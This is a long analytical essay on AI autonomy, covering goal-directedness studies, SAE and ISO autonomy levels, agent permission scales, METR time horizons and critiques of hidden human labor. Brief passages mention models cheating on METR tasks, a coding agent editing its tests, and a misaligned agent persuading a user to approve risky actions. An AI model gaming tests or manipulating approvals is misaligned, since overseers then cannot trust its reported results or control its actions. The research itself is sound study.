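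*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. It defines goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", so a less capable model can score higher than a more capable one if it uses its abilities more fully.

Their test takes place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. The model types commands to measure, lift and stack. Every measurement contains random error, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, and the model may measure as often as it likes. In one task it has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The researchers also test measuring as a separate task, and from those results they simulate the towers the model would build if it measured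 equally well during the larger task. Its score is:

(actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choices)

With four blocks, a tower of two chosen at random is 15 centimeters high on average, and a tower of the two tallest is 17. A model that could measure the blocks perfectly, but whose towers averaged 16.5, would score 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

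Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 random starting points per task. Some tasks required the models to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the software replaced one command in five with a random one and added a distracting Wikipedia passage to one update in five.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers could not be certain that these two fell short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its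 results, though they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

Long conversations can degrade a model's performance, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length does not fully explain the shortfall. The models may have been balancing the request against habits from training, such as keeping answers short. In Dennett's terms, the goal "build a decent tower without much fuss" would then predict their behavior better than "build the tallest tower".

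The study tested only goals stated in the prompt, so its results don't cover goals that training may have instilled. It also left out models trained to reason at length before answering, because they often made up the simulated world's replies. Many newer agents use such models.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models that fail do so in a consistent direction. They split error into two parts:

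error = bias² + variance

A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its total error that comes from variance rather than bias, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model answers the same question 30 times and picks the same wrong option each time, its error is all bias, but if its answers scatter, much of the error is variance. The researchers drew at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety.

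Incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, a trend the researchers call noisy. When they trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the minimum of a mathematical function, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks got larger.

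From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely. However, they measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance and bias both fall. For example, if a larger model cuts its total error from 10 to 4 while the share from variance rises from 30% to 50%, variance falls from 3 to 2 and squared bias from 7 to 2.

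The researchers also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They warn that when training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. For example, a coding agent that has learned to edit its tests might make that mistake every time. Their method also compares results across separate runs of a task, so it cannot show whether a model holds to one goal within a run. An agent that steadily pursued one unintended goal in half its runs and a different one in the rest would show high variance, even though it pursued a goal in every run.

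## Engineering levels of autonomy

The best-known early scale for ranking how a machine and its operator divide a task comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 meters a second, so someone on a ship who sends acoustic commands to a vehicle 3 kilometers below waits about four seconds to see the effect of each one. With that delay, it makes sense to give some of the work to a computer on the vehicle.

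Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways to divide work between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person makes all the decisions and the computer only carries them out. The computer lists options at level 2, suggests one at level 3 and selects one at level 4, though the person need not follow it. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person time to stop it before it acts. From level 7 on, the computer does the whole job. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and decides whether to report at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

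The scale uses one number to rank who chooses, who acts and what the person learns, so a higher level does not always mean more operational independence. At levels 7, 8 and 9, the computer needs no human input during the job, and the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards. Level 10 adds some self-direction, because the computer chooses whether to act.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each function its own level of automation. An air traffic control system might therefore track aircraft with little human help and still leave all routing decisions to the controller. They wanted designers to consider first how automation affects people, who may lose skills or trust the machine too much, and then how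 reliable it is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

### Six driving levels

The most widely used scale today ranks driving automation. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published it in 2014 and released the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The scale covers a defined driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to it, planning maneuvers and signaling. It also covers the fallback, in which someone or something has to take over the driving or bring the car to a safe stop because the system has failed or the car has left the conditions the system was designed for.

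| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Handles the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who has to be ready to take over | Set conditions |
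| 4, high | System | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car may have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for freeway traffic jams. They also depend on the roles that designers expect people to play, so a feature's level doesn't show what anyone did on a particular trip. According to ISO/SAE, someone who stops watching the road while cruise control holds the speed still has the role of driver.

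A higher level also doesn't imply greater ability. A Level 4 shuttle might only circle a corporate campus, while a Level 3 feature could drive on freeways across a whole country. The shuttle ranks higher because it can reach a safe stop without a person, and it remains Level 4 even if remote staff sometimes advise it.

The ISO/SAE committee lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms, along with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". SAE gives two main reasons for rejecting "autonomous". First, the word hides whether a vehicle depends on outside entities, for example for data it cannot collect itself. SAE would call a dependent vehicle "cooperative". Second, autonomy in law means self-governance, and SAE argues that even the most advanced driving systems are not self-governing, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

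The first objection would not apply to a car that carried all its maps and sensors and never used a network, but the second still would, because the car would go where its passenger sent it. The second objection's point about algorithms is weak because all software runs on them, so it would rule out self-governance for any computer, whatever it did. Its point about obedience is stronger because a system could disobey its users. The first objection only partly overlaps with the critics' concern about human labor, because SAE's "outside entities" also include other vehicles and roadside equipment.

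### Standards that define the word

ISO's robotics vocabulary, ISO 8373, does define autonomy for robots, as the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, based on the robot's current state and what it senses. A robot vacuum that cleans an apartment while its owner is at work has this kind of autonomy. This is close to operational independence, but it also requires the robot to respond to its surroundings.

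The general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), has a much more demanding definition. As quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), it defines an autonomous system as one that can change its goal or its "intended domain of use" without outside direction or supervision. The robot vacuum does not meet this definition however long it runs alone, because it cannot switch itself to a task other than cleaning or extend its work to other apartments.

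Because of the "or" in that definition, a system can qualify without a new final goal, which Yamada's strong autonomy requires. A delivery robot that began serving another town without anyone's permission would qualify because it had changed its domain of use, even though it was still delivering parcels.

Gipiškis and colleagues group this definition with those that treat autonomy as an absence of human oversight. This grouping misses the definition's central condition, that the system can change its mission or domain. They report that the same standard lists six degrees of automation, and that a system at the highest degree performs its entire mission without external intervention. Under the standard's definition, such a system would still not be autonomous unless it could change the mission or domain.

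EU lawmakers take another approach in the new machinery rules, under which mobile machinery is autonomous if it ensures all its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's permanent interaction. The Bavarian research institute bidt presents this definition alongside the ISO/IEC one in its entry *autonomous systems*. It objects that a machine would stop counting as autonomous as soon as one safety function failed, when it would be more natural to say that the machine had stopped being safe.

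### Scales for AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents also define them differently, with OpenAI emphasizing independence and Anthropic emphasizing self-direction. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's description of systems in which language models direct their own processes and choice of tools.

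Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels for their autonomy scale, replacing the driver with a "principal", the person or group on whose behalf the agent acts. At level 0 the agent can act only as the principal dictates. At level 3 it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight or control. They consider level 5 undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and its alignment is robust.

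They rank an agent's effect on the world separately. A system scores 0 if it can only observe, wherever it operates, and 5 if it has comprehensive control of a physical environment. They contrast a financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars.

Another approach ranks agents by what is left for the user to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they give one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, the same request at all five levels. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT.

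| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the plan between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can comment and request changes but cannot take control. |
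| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs consent for an important step. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off. |

In this scheme the user is whoever makes the initial request, and that may be another AI system. Feng and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialized agent and so becomes that agent's user. An agent at level 1 could therefore work all day for another program with no person present, so no one can tell from the level alone how much human labor a service needs.

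### What a system can do, may do and does

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil propose two scales instead of one. The company needed a way to approve AI agents for internal use. The capability scale runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run an entire operation. The permission scale runs from A1 to A5. At A1 people carry out the work and call on the agent for single tasks, at A2 the agent only gives advice, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits but do not supervise the steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

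Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets a ceiling on its permission. They then lower the permission until they find the risk acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 work, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 work, but the company allows it only to advise because a sizing mistake cannot be undone once the equipment is down a well.

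The rating depends on what reviewers count as the system. Each agent in the drilling-data system rates C3, but the whole system rates C4 because a supervising agent coordinates the others toward a single goal. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a narrow scope. That fits poorly with their ceiling, which would keep a C2 forecasting tool at A2 even for a harmless task.

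Capability is what a system can do without restrictions, permission is what its operator allows, and observed use is what happens when people work with it. Feng and colleagues show why safety rules need to consider both capability and permission. Suppose a company treats an agent's ability to earn its own revenue as a warning sign. A level 5 agent that earns money alone would trigger the warning, while a level 4 agent that needs one approval would not. If any user would give that approval, the two agents pose similar risks.

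METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability with a "time horizon". Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve that relates an agent's success to the time people needed. One can write the curve as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

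Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, half of one-hour tasks, and 20% of four-hour tasks. The agent may finish a one-hour task in a few minutes, so a time horizon does not show how long a system can run unattended. Nobody helps the agent during the test, so the result shows what the model can do when left to act freely in a test environment, but not how much freedom a customer would allow it.

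The measurement also depends on how testers score attempts in which the model cheats. For this reason, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and it did not regard the figures as robust. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, succeeds without cheating in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the testers discard those attempts. Its 50% time horizon would therefore be shorter than eight hours under the first rule and longer under the other two.

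Anthropic's 2026 index of AI research automation measures observed use. The company reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, which is at the fourth level of Anthropic's scale. The figure shows how one company divided its work in one month. That share could rise because the model improved, managers gave it more freedom, or staff took on projects that suited it. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have reason to want an independent count.

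### One coding agent at two permission settings

The coding agent in the earlier example either needs approval for every command or runs freely overnight. If a developer asks it to repair an online shop's checkout page and the repair takes 40 commands, the developer has to approve all 40 at the stricter setting. At the freer setting, the agent works in a copy of the project and saves each change so that the developer can undo it.

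The agent's capability is the same at both settings. Zheng and colleagues rate the most advanced coding tools C4, and the agent's time horizon would not change with the developer's preferences. On their permission scale, working with approvals is A3 and running unsupervised overnight is A4. If the developer stayed to watch, the freer setting could also count as A3, because a person would be supervising and the changes are reversible.

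The five user roles fit less well when the user must approve every command. The agent still makes the whole plan by itself, as a level 4 agent does, but it takes no step without consent, which Feng and colleagues list as a feature of level 1.

Observed use may differ again. A busy developer might approve all 40 commands without reading them. The record would contain 40 human decisions, though none of them changed anything. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping and leave open how designers can prevent it. Another developer might let the agent run all night and then spend an hour reading every change before releasing it. The stricter setting would have produced less scrutiny, but it would have given the first developer a chance to stop a harmful command before it ran, while the second would have found it only in the morning.

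### Whether a single ladder misleads

The best-known criticism of such scales is *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013). It argues that autonomy has at least two dimensions, a machine's ability to take care of itself and its freedom from outside control. A single scale can't show when a machine has more freedom than competence, which leads people to trust it too much, or more competence than freedom, which leaves it underused.

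They also argue that autonomy is a relation between a machine, a task and a situation. No machine can do everything everywhere, so "a level 8 machine" means little until someone specifies the job. Automating one step also changes the rest of the work, because people have to coordinate with the machine, watch for its failures and learn new skills. A scale that only reassigns tasks from people to machines leaves out that new work. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended in 2012 that the US military abandon levels of autonomy.

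The SAE levels answer part of this well because they apply to a specific feature in stated conditions, so they already name a task and a situation. Drivers also need a simple answer to whether they have to watch the road, and the boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 gives one. Zheng and colleagues add that the lawyers and risk officers who review AI systems will ignore a scheme that is too complicated, or apply it inconsistently.

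The answer works less well for agents that can do many kinds of tasks, and researchers have recently accepted part of the criticism by using more than one scale. Zheng and colleagues use two, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) combines the five user roles with five levels of "agency", meaning what an agent can perceive and affect. At the lowest level of agency, an agent only works with text that someone gives it. At the highest, it can take actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments or filing documents.

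Safin and Balta compare a program that scans new laws around the clock and posts summaries with one that changes an official database whenever a clerk tells it to. The scanning program ranks higher on autonomy, but the database program can do more damage. Safin and Balta also dispute that designers can set an agent's autonomy and its powers independently. When people check an agent less, they catch fewer of its errors, so it can work reliably only if its powers are narrower.

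The meaning of a level can change when people reuse a scale. At level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user can only read a log and switch the agent off. In Safin and Balta's adaptation, the person at level 5 monitors the agent and can intervene. Two companies could therefore both report "level 5" and mean different kinds of human control.

### Goals and labor outside the scale

Few levels on these scales depend on where a system's goals come from. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) excludes decisions about "whether, when and where to travel" from the driving task. Its example of a Level 5 car can use every mapped US road that a person could drive, but the user enters the destination, so the car has the highest possible rank without a final goal of its own. Lassiter and Bent, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, treat autonomy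 and the pursuit of goals as separate dimensions.

A low level does not guarantee protection against misalignment either. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent at level 4 could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions, gaining influence while its level stayed the same. Time-horizon measurements cannot settle the separate dispute over whether systems that can do longer tasks are also more likely to acquire goals of their own.

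The scales also omit most of the labor around a task. For a fleet of Level 4 vehicles on a closed campus, ISO/SAE describes a dispatching entity that checks each vehicle's readiness, puts it into service and later takes it out. This work is not part of the driving task, so the number of people doing it does not affect the vehicles' level. Neither does the number of people who labeled the images used to train the driving software.

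For AI agents, the omission can extend to human work done while the agent is running. Feng and colleagues base an agent's level only on the user's involvement. If a company hired a hundred contractors to correct an agent's answers before customers saw them, the customers' involvement would not change, so the agent could keep its level. An auditor would have to look at the company's payroll to find the contractors.

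## The argument from hidden labor

For more than a decade, social scientists have tried to find out who works behind products that run on AI. They interview workers, watch people use the machines and spend months in laboratories. Critics use this research to argue, sometimes in the same sentence, that the products are not autonomous and that companies harm workers by calling the products autonomous, but the evidence does not support both claims equally well.

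### From automation to heteromation

Early roboticists hoped for a "lights-out factory", where machines would work around the clock in the dark. Ekbia and Nardi coined "heteromation" for a different arrangement, in which designers leave critical parts of the work to users. They argue that automation drove many people out of their jobs, and that heteromation now draws them back into work on worse terms.

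Nardi and Ekbia (2017) give everyday examples in *Automation and Heteromation*. Shoppers scan their own groceries, a job cashiers used to do for wages. Diners write the reviews that Yelp's business depends on. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where companies post small online tasks, earned about $2 an hour, and many needed the money for basic living expenses.

The term "heteromation" has a functional part, that a system needs people in order to work, and an economic part, that those people get little or nothing. Ekbia and Nardi, in *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*, define it by the economic part alone, as the extraction of value from cheap or free labor in computer networks. The ILO researchers Rani and Williams use it mainly for the functional part. A system can have the functional part without the economic part. If a supermarket paid its customers a cashier's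 wage to scan their groceries, the checkout would still need people, but nobody would be working for free.

Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović (2015), in *On the Margins of the Machine*, apply the idea to robots and describe a recurring sequence. A company promises that a new machine will take over some activity, but the technology falls short. Users, customers or low-paid workers then make up the difference without acknowledgment or reward. One example is the Roomba robot vacuum, whose owners have to clear the floor, put up barriers where it might get stuck, and retrieve it from parts of the house it can't navigate.

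Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri came to the subject through the tasks that software cannot finish. New Statesman gives the example of an Uber driver with a new haircut. When the company's algorithm no longer recognizes the driver's face, a person checks the picture. In Harvard Business Review's *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain*, Gray and Suri compare such services to the Wizard of Oz, who turned out to be a man pulling levers. They also describe a "paradox of automation's last mile". The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Gray as saying that every technical advance creates new needs that require people.

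Sociologist Antonio Casilli, who wrote *Waiting for Robots*, often cites the original Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine of 1770 that toured for 84 years with a person hidden inside. In his interview with Arets, in *The myth of automation*, he says that automation has created more work, and that this work is often worse. He puts the number of data workers worldwide at roughly 150 million, a figure he attributes to World Bank or Oxford estimates. New Statesman reported 20 million ghost workers and credited the Pew Research Center. These figures probably cover different groups, and nobody has an exact count.

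Nemer and Sobral make the most sweeping claim, that the labor of ghost workers and content moderators "does not merely supplement automation; it animates it". If they are right, these people are more than a backup for the machine's occasional failures, and the product would not function without them. Whether they are right depends a great deal on when the people do their work.

### Before, during and around the run

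*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) divides online piecework for AI into preparation (producing the data a system learns from), verification (checking its output) and impersonation (doing the job customers believe the software is doing). This division nearly sorts the work by when it happens, but verification can happen before a customer sees the result or long afterwards. To judge operational independence, it is more useful to ask what would happen if the workers stopped.

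| When people work | Examples | If they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Before run time | Labeling images, writing model answers, recording voices, guiding a robot's arm through a movement | The finished version would keep running |
| During run time | Watching camera feeds, steering a robot, impersonating a chatbot | The task would fail or change at once |
| Around run time | Clearing floors, repairing machines, rating released versions | The system would work for a while, then get worse or break down |

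The work in the first row often includes more than labeling. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) reports that some workers have to supply the data themselves by reading texts aloud or uploading selfies and photographs of their homes. Users do some of this work unpaid, for example when they identify traffic lights to prove to a website that they are human.

Some run-time workers simply imitate software. Williams and Miceli cite research on supposedly AI-powered smart cameras whose "algorithm" was a group of workers in Madagascar, who watched the video feeds in day and night shifts and picked out anything unusual. Williams and Miceli also cite a London investment firm's study that found no evidence of AI in 40% of 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies. They treat this as a sign of how common concealed labor is, but the evidence is weak, since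 a start-up without AI might be running ordinary software.

A single activity can belong to two rows. If the company behind the cameras trained later versions of its software on the workers' alerts, the same click would both raise an alarm and provide training data.

Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, published in 2026 on a site of the Social Science Research Council, shows all three kinds of labor in one place. A researcher spent a year in a robotics lab whose humanoid robot had failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. Engineers had guided its movements by hand and arranged the space to suit its limits. One night it jerkily succeeded, and that attempt became one second of a demonstration video.

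At a conference the researcher attended, a speaker asked his humanoid robot for a hug, and it hugged him. An operator with a virtual-reality headset was controlling its every movement, out of the audience's sight. At a robot race, another humanoid finished an obstacle course with four engineers around it, but the camera operator filmed only the robot. Two of the engineers supported a frame to catch it if it fell, and the other two steered it with a keyboard and a remote.

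Back in the lab, repairs often took several days and sometimes two weeks. Even experienced engineers made wrong moves that forced them to take the machine apart again. When a four-legged robot lost contact with its control system and the researcher asked what had gone wrong, two engineers laughed and said there were thirty possibilities. The engineers didn't consider this work impressive, and one called it "tinkering". The researcher concludes that the labor goes unseen partly because the people who do it consider it unimportant.

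The hug and the race involved almost no operational independence, and the staging misled the people who applauded. If the arm in the bottle video moved by itself that night, it was independent for one attempt, though the video misled viewers about how often it failed. A year among prototypes is also weak support for the researcher's general claim that machine autonomy "is not a real feature". A fleet of thousands of robotaxis with about 70 remote staff on duty cannot depend on people the way the racing robot did.

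### The argument from dependence

Critics rarely set out the argument in steps, but it runs like this:

1. Systems that companies sell as autonomous depend on human labor.
2. Whatever depends on human labor is not autonomous.
3. So these systems are not autonomous.

Research on hidden labor strongly supports the first step. The second step is harder to assess because "depends" covers so many relationships, from an operator directly controlling a system to someone having labeled a picture three years ago.

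If "autonomous" means operationally independent, the second step holds almost by definition for labor that a system needs while it runs. Without the workers in Madagascar, the cameras would record a burglar and nobody would raise the alarm. Independence comes in degrees, so a system that needs help on one task in a thousand is only slightly dependent overall, though it still depends on help for that task.

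The second step fails for past labor. A surgeon owes her skill to her teachers, her textbooks and the patients she practiced on, but nobody concludes that she cannot remove an appendix without her old professors. As a trainee, she was not operating independently, because a senior colleague stood beside her and told her where to cut. Now she operates independently of her teachers, though she still relies on the nurses and the anesthetist in the room. A consistent standard would therefore count her reliance on her colleagues but not on her teachers, just as it would count a robotaxi's reliance on the staff who respond to its requests for help but not on the people who labeled its training images.

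A critic could insist that past labor also counts against a system's autonomy. By that standard no person has ever been autonomous, because other people raised and taught all of us. That is a respectable view of human life, but it removes the basis for criticizing AI companies, since a chatbot would lack autonomy only in the way its users do.

Karl Marx's distinction between living and dead labor offers another way to state the disagreement. Kirk, in *The Fetish of Autonomy*, writes that AI relies on both, where dead labor means past work stored in code, datasets and servers. He follows Marx in asking who creates the value that a company sells, and past work clearly matters to that question. But reliance on past work does not show whether a system needs people working now, since a stone bridge is also dead labor in this sense and carries traffic long after its masons have finished.

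Whether human work before or after a run counts against a system's autonomy depends on the task and the period. A Roomba can vacuum a cleared floor for an hour without help, but it can't keep a cluttered apartment clean for a month. Repairs also matter for self-sufficiency, a system's ability to keep existing and running without people to power, repair, supply or pay for it. A robot could finish every job unaided and still depend on people for power, repairs, supplies and money.

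Whether PARO, a robotic baby seal for people with dementia, is autonomous depends on the task. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, says that it acts autonomously while it responds to its surroundings. Researchers who observed it in an American nursing home found that residents often ignored it until staff, relatives or other residents got them interested, so Ekbia and colleagues treat it as a model case of heteromation. Both descriptions are accurate, because PARO can move without help when someone strokes it, but it rarely improves the mood of a resident who is watching television unless a person steps in.

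Ekbia and colleagues allow for degrees of autonomy. They distinguish heteromation, in which a system always requires people, from "mixed autonomy", in which a robot does some tasks by itself and relies on people for others, such as identifying an image. A robotaxi that drives most of its route unaided and sometimes asks for advice fits mixed autonomy much better. Rani and Williams nevertheless cite remote assistance to "autonomous" vehicles when they describe AI in general as a system of heteromation.

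### Four cases from the ILO researchers

Rani and Williams rest their case on language models, automated vehicles, content moderation and medical diagnostics. The argument from dependence works differently in each.

For language models, all the labor that critics describe takes place before the model runs. It leaves the annotators' values in the model, but the model doesn't depend on the annotators while it runs, just as a surgeon may hold her scalpel the way her professor did without needing him in the room. The argument from hidden labor therefore fails for chatbots, except where a company has hired people to impersonate the software, as Williams and Miceli report that some do.

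Self-driving cars involve both kinds of labor. The people who label pedestrians and road signs finish their work before a car sets out, so, like the surgeon's teachers, they don't reduce its operational independence. Remote assistants do reduce it, because they advise the car while it is driving. Rani and Williams go further and call full autonomy "deeply dependent" on people. Justifying "deeply" would require evidence of how often cars ask for help, which the companies have refused to publish. One of the two studies that Rani and Williams cite at this point took place in a simulator, so it can't show how often robotaxis need advice on real streets.

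Content moderation is the critics' strongest case. Software can flag keywords, but it struggles with satire, cultural nuance and intent, so human moderators decide the cases it can't while the platform is running. If they all stopped working, the software would still remove some posts, but it would wrongly leave up or delete others, and users would notice within hours. A platform that relied on moderators in this way would therefore be making a false claim if it advertised fully autonomous moderation, whatever share of posts the software handled alone. Moderators also filter violent material out of the text used to train language models, but that work counts as past labor.

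In diagnostics, people label medical images before run time, and companies sometimes give this job to crowdworkers without medical training to save money. During run time, a physician validates the software's recommendation. It is not clear whether this counts as dependence, because the software can produce its reading without the physician, and a hospital adds her because the reading might be wrong. The system may be independent at marking suspicious areas on an image but not at reaching a diagnosis that a hospital can act on. Rani and Williams also warn of automation bias, the tendency of clinicians to rely too much on the software. A physician who accepts every recommendation doesn't change the result, so her presence doesn't show whether the software needs her, although it may give patients a false sense of security.

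### Training that never ends

Critics have a good answer to the surgeon comparison, because training in the AI industry usually continues after a system starts work, while the comparison assumes that it stops first. "Data work will remain necessary as long as we continue to develop AI", Casilli told Arets, because companies constantly retrain their systems, adapt them to new customers and check them for errors. Since 2007, Google has run Raterhub, a platform where workers improve its algorithms by verifying search results.

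The Guardian's Varsha Bansal, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Has a Secret* (2025), found the same pattern behind Google's chatbots. Each new model comes with a promise of higher accuracy, so the raters have to check again whether its responses are safe. Users also give OpenAI feedback whenever they rate a ChatGPT answer thumbs up or thumbs down, and Williams and Miceli point out that the company would otherwise have to pay someone for it. Fabian Ferrari, an Oxford researcher, told New Statesman that AI systems are "always in a state of becoming rather than being".

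The surgeon objection was about a finished version doing a task, but this reply is about a line of products over several years, which does need the raters. If all the raters went on strike tonight, a chatbot would answer tomorrow's questions about as well as today's. Its faults would go uncorrected, and after a year it would have no information about recent events unless it could look them up. If the camera watchers in Madagascar went on strike tonight, the service would stop at once. A surgeon also has to keep learning, and one who has not read a journal in twenty years may be dangerous, but she can still operate without a teacher.

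So the reply does show that many AI products lack operational independence over long periods. How long a product can run without new human work depends on how fast its task changes. Rules about slang and slurs can go out of date within weeks, so a moderation system soon needs people again. A chess program needs no further data work because the rules of chess don't change. An honest claim of independence would therefore state how long a version can run before its makers have to bring people in to update it.

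Critics and technologists also disagree about whether companies will always need people for this work. Tubaro and colleagues foresee technologies that push workers to the margins without replacing them. The journalist Karen Hao writes of laborers who train algorithms "until they've automated their own jobs away". Kirk concedes that AI might do even the hidden work, though he expects that to lead to either extreme inequality or a socialist reorganization of the economy. Developers already replace some human examples with synthetic data and with answers that a computer can check. None of these writers measures how much human labor a new model takes compared with the last one. That figure would be better evidence of future demand for this work than the fact that companies still hire raters.

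### The argument from concealment

The other argument makes no claim about how a system works. It concerns what happens to people when companies describe it in a certain way:

1. When companies call a product autonomous, buyers, lawmakers and the public tend to overlook the people whose work it requires.
2. People whose work goes unnoticed find it harder to get decent pay, protection and credit, and companies find it easier to avoid blame.
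3. So calling such products autonomous harms these workers and weakens accountability.

There is good evidence that human labor is concealed. The operator at the robot demonstration stood out of sight, and the race footage left out the engineers. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *What's behind the AI boom?* (2024) accuses technology companies of presenting their products as "shining, autonomous machines". In a talk reported by Harvard Law School, Gray said that companies often sell ghost work as "the magic button of the Internet". Rani and Williams report that non-disclosure agreements keep some content moderators from seeking independent care for the psychological effects of their work, so they have to rely on doctors approved by their employer.

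The ILO surveys of 2022–23 document working conditions that remain out of view. Indian data workers earned 44% less an hour at outsourcing firms than on microtask platforms. At the Kenyan rate of US$1.10 an hour, a 40-hour week pays US$44, or about US$190 a month, roughly half the US$400 that Casilli mentions for Kenyan data workers. The gap may reflect longer hours, bonuses, wages from a later date or a different group of workers.

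These workers average more than 40 hours a week, with regular night shifts. Over half of the Indian workers at outsourcing firms had no social security coverage. Some moderators have to finish a task every 50 seconds, which means 576 decisions in an eight-hour shift without breaks. A Kenyan worker who kept up that pace at the survey's hourly rate would earn about a cent and a half per decision.

Location explains much of the pay. Williams and Miceli report that US contractors who worked on ChatGPT earned $15 an hour, while Kenyans who did similar work for the same client earned less than $2 and had to sort through descriptions of murder, torture and child sexual abuse. Public descriptions of ChatGPT were the same in both countries, so the word "autonomous" cannot account for that difference. Garment workers in poor countries also earn very little, though their products are not described as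 autonomous. Rani and Williams themselves point to lower labor costs and weaker institutions in the countries that receive the work. Nemer and Sobral attribute ghost work to global inequality, platforms that undervalue certain kinds of labor, and "narratives of automation that mask dependence". The word "autonomous" is at most part of the third cause, and nobody has measured how much pay would rise if companies stopped using it.

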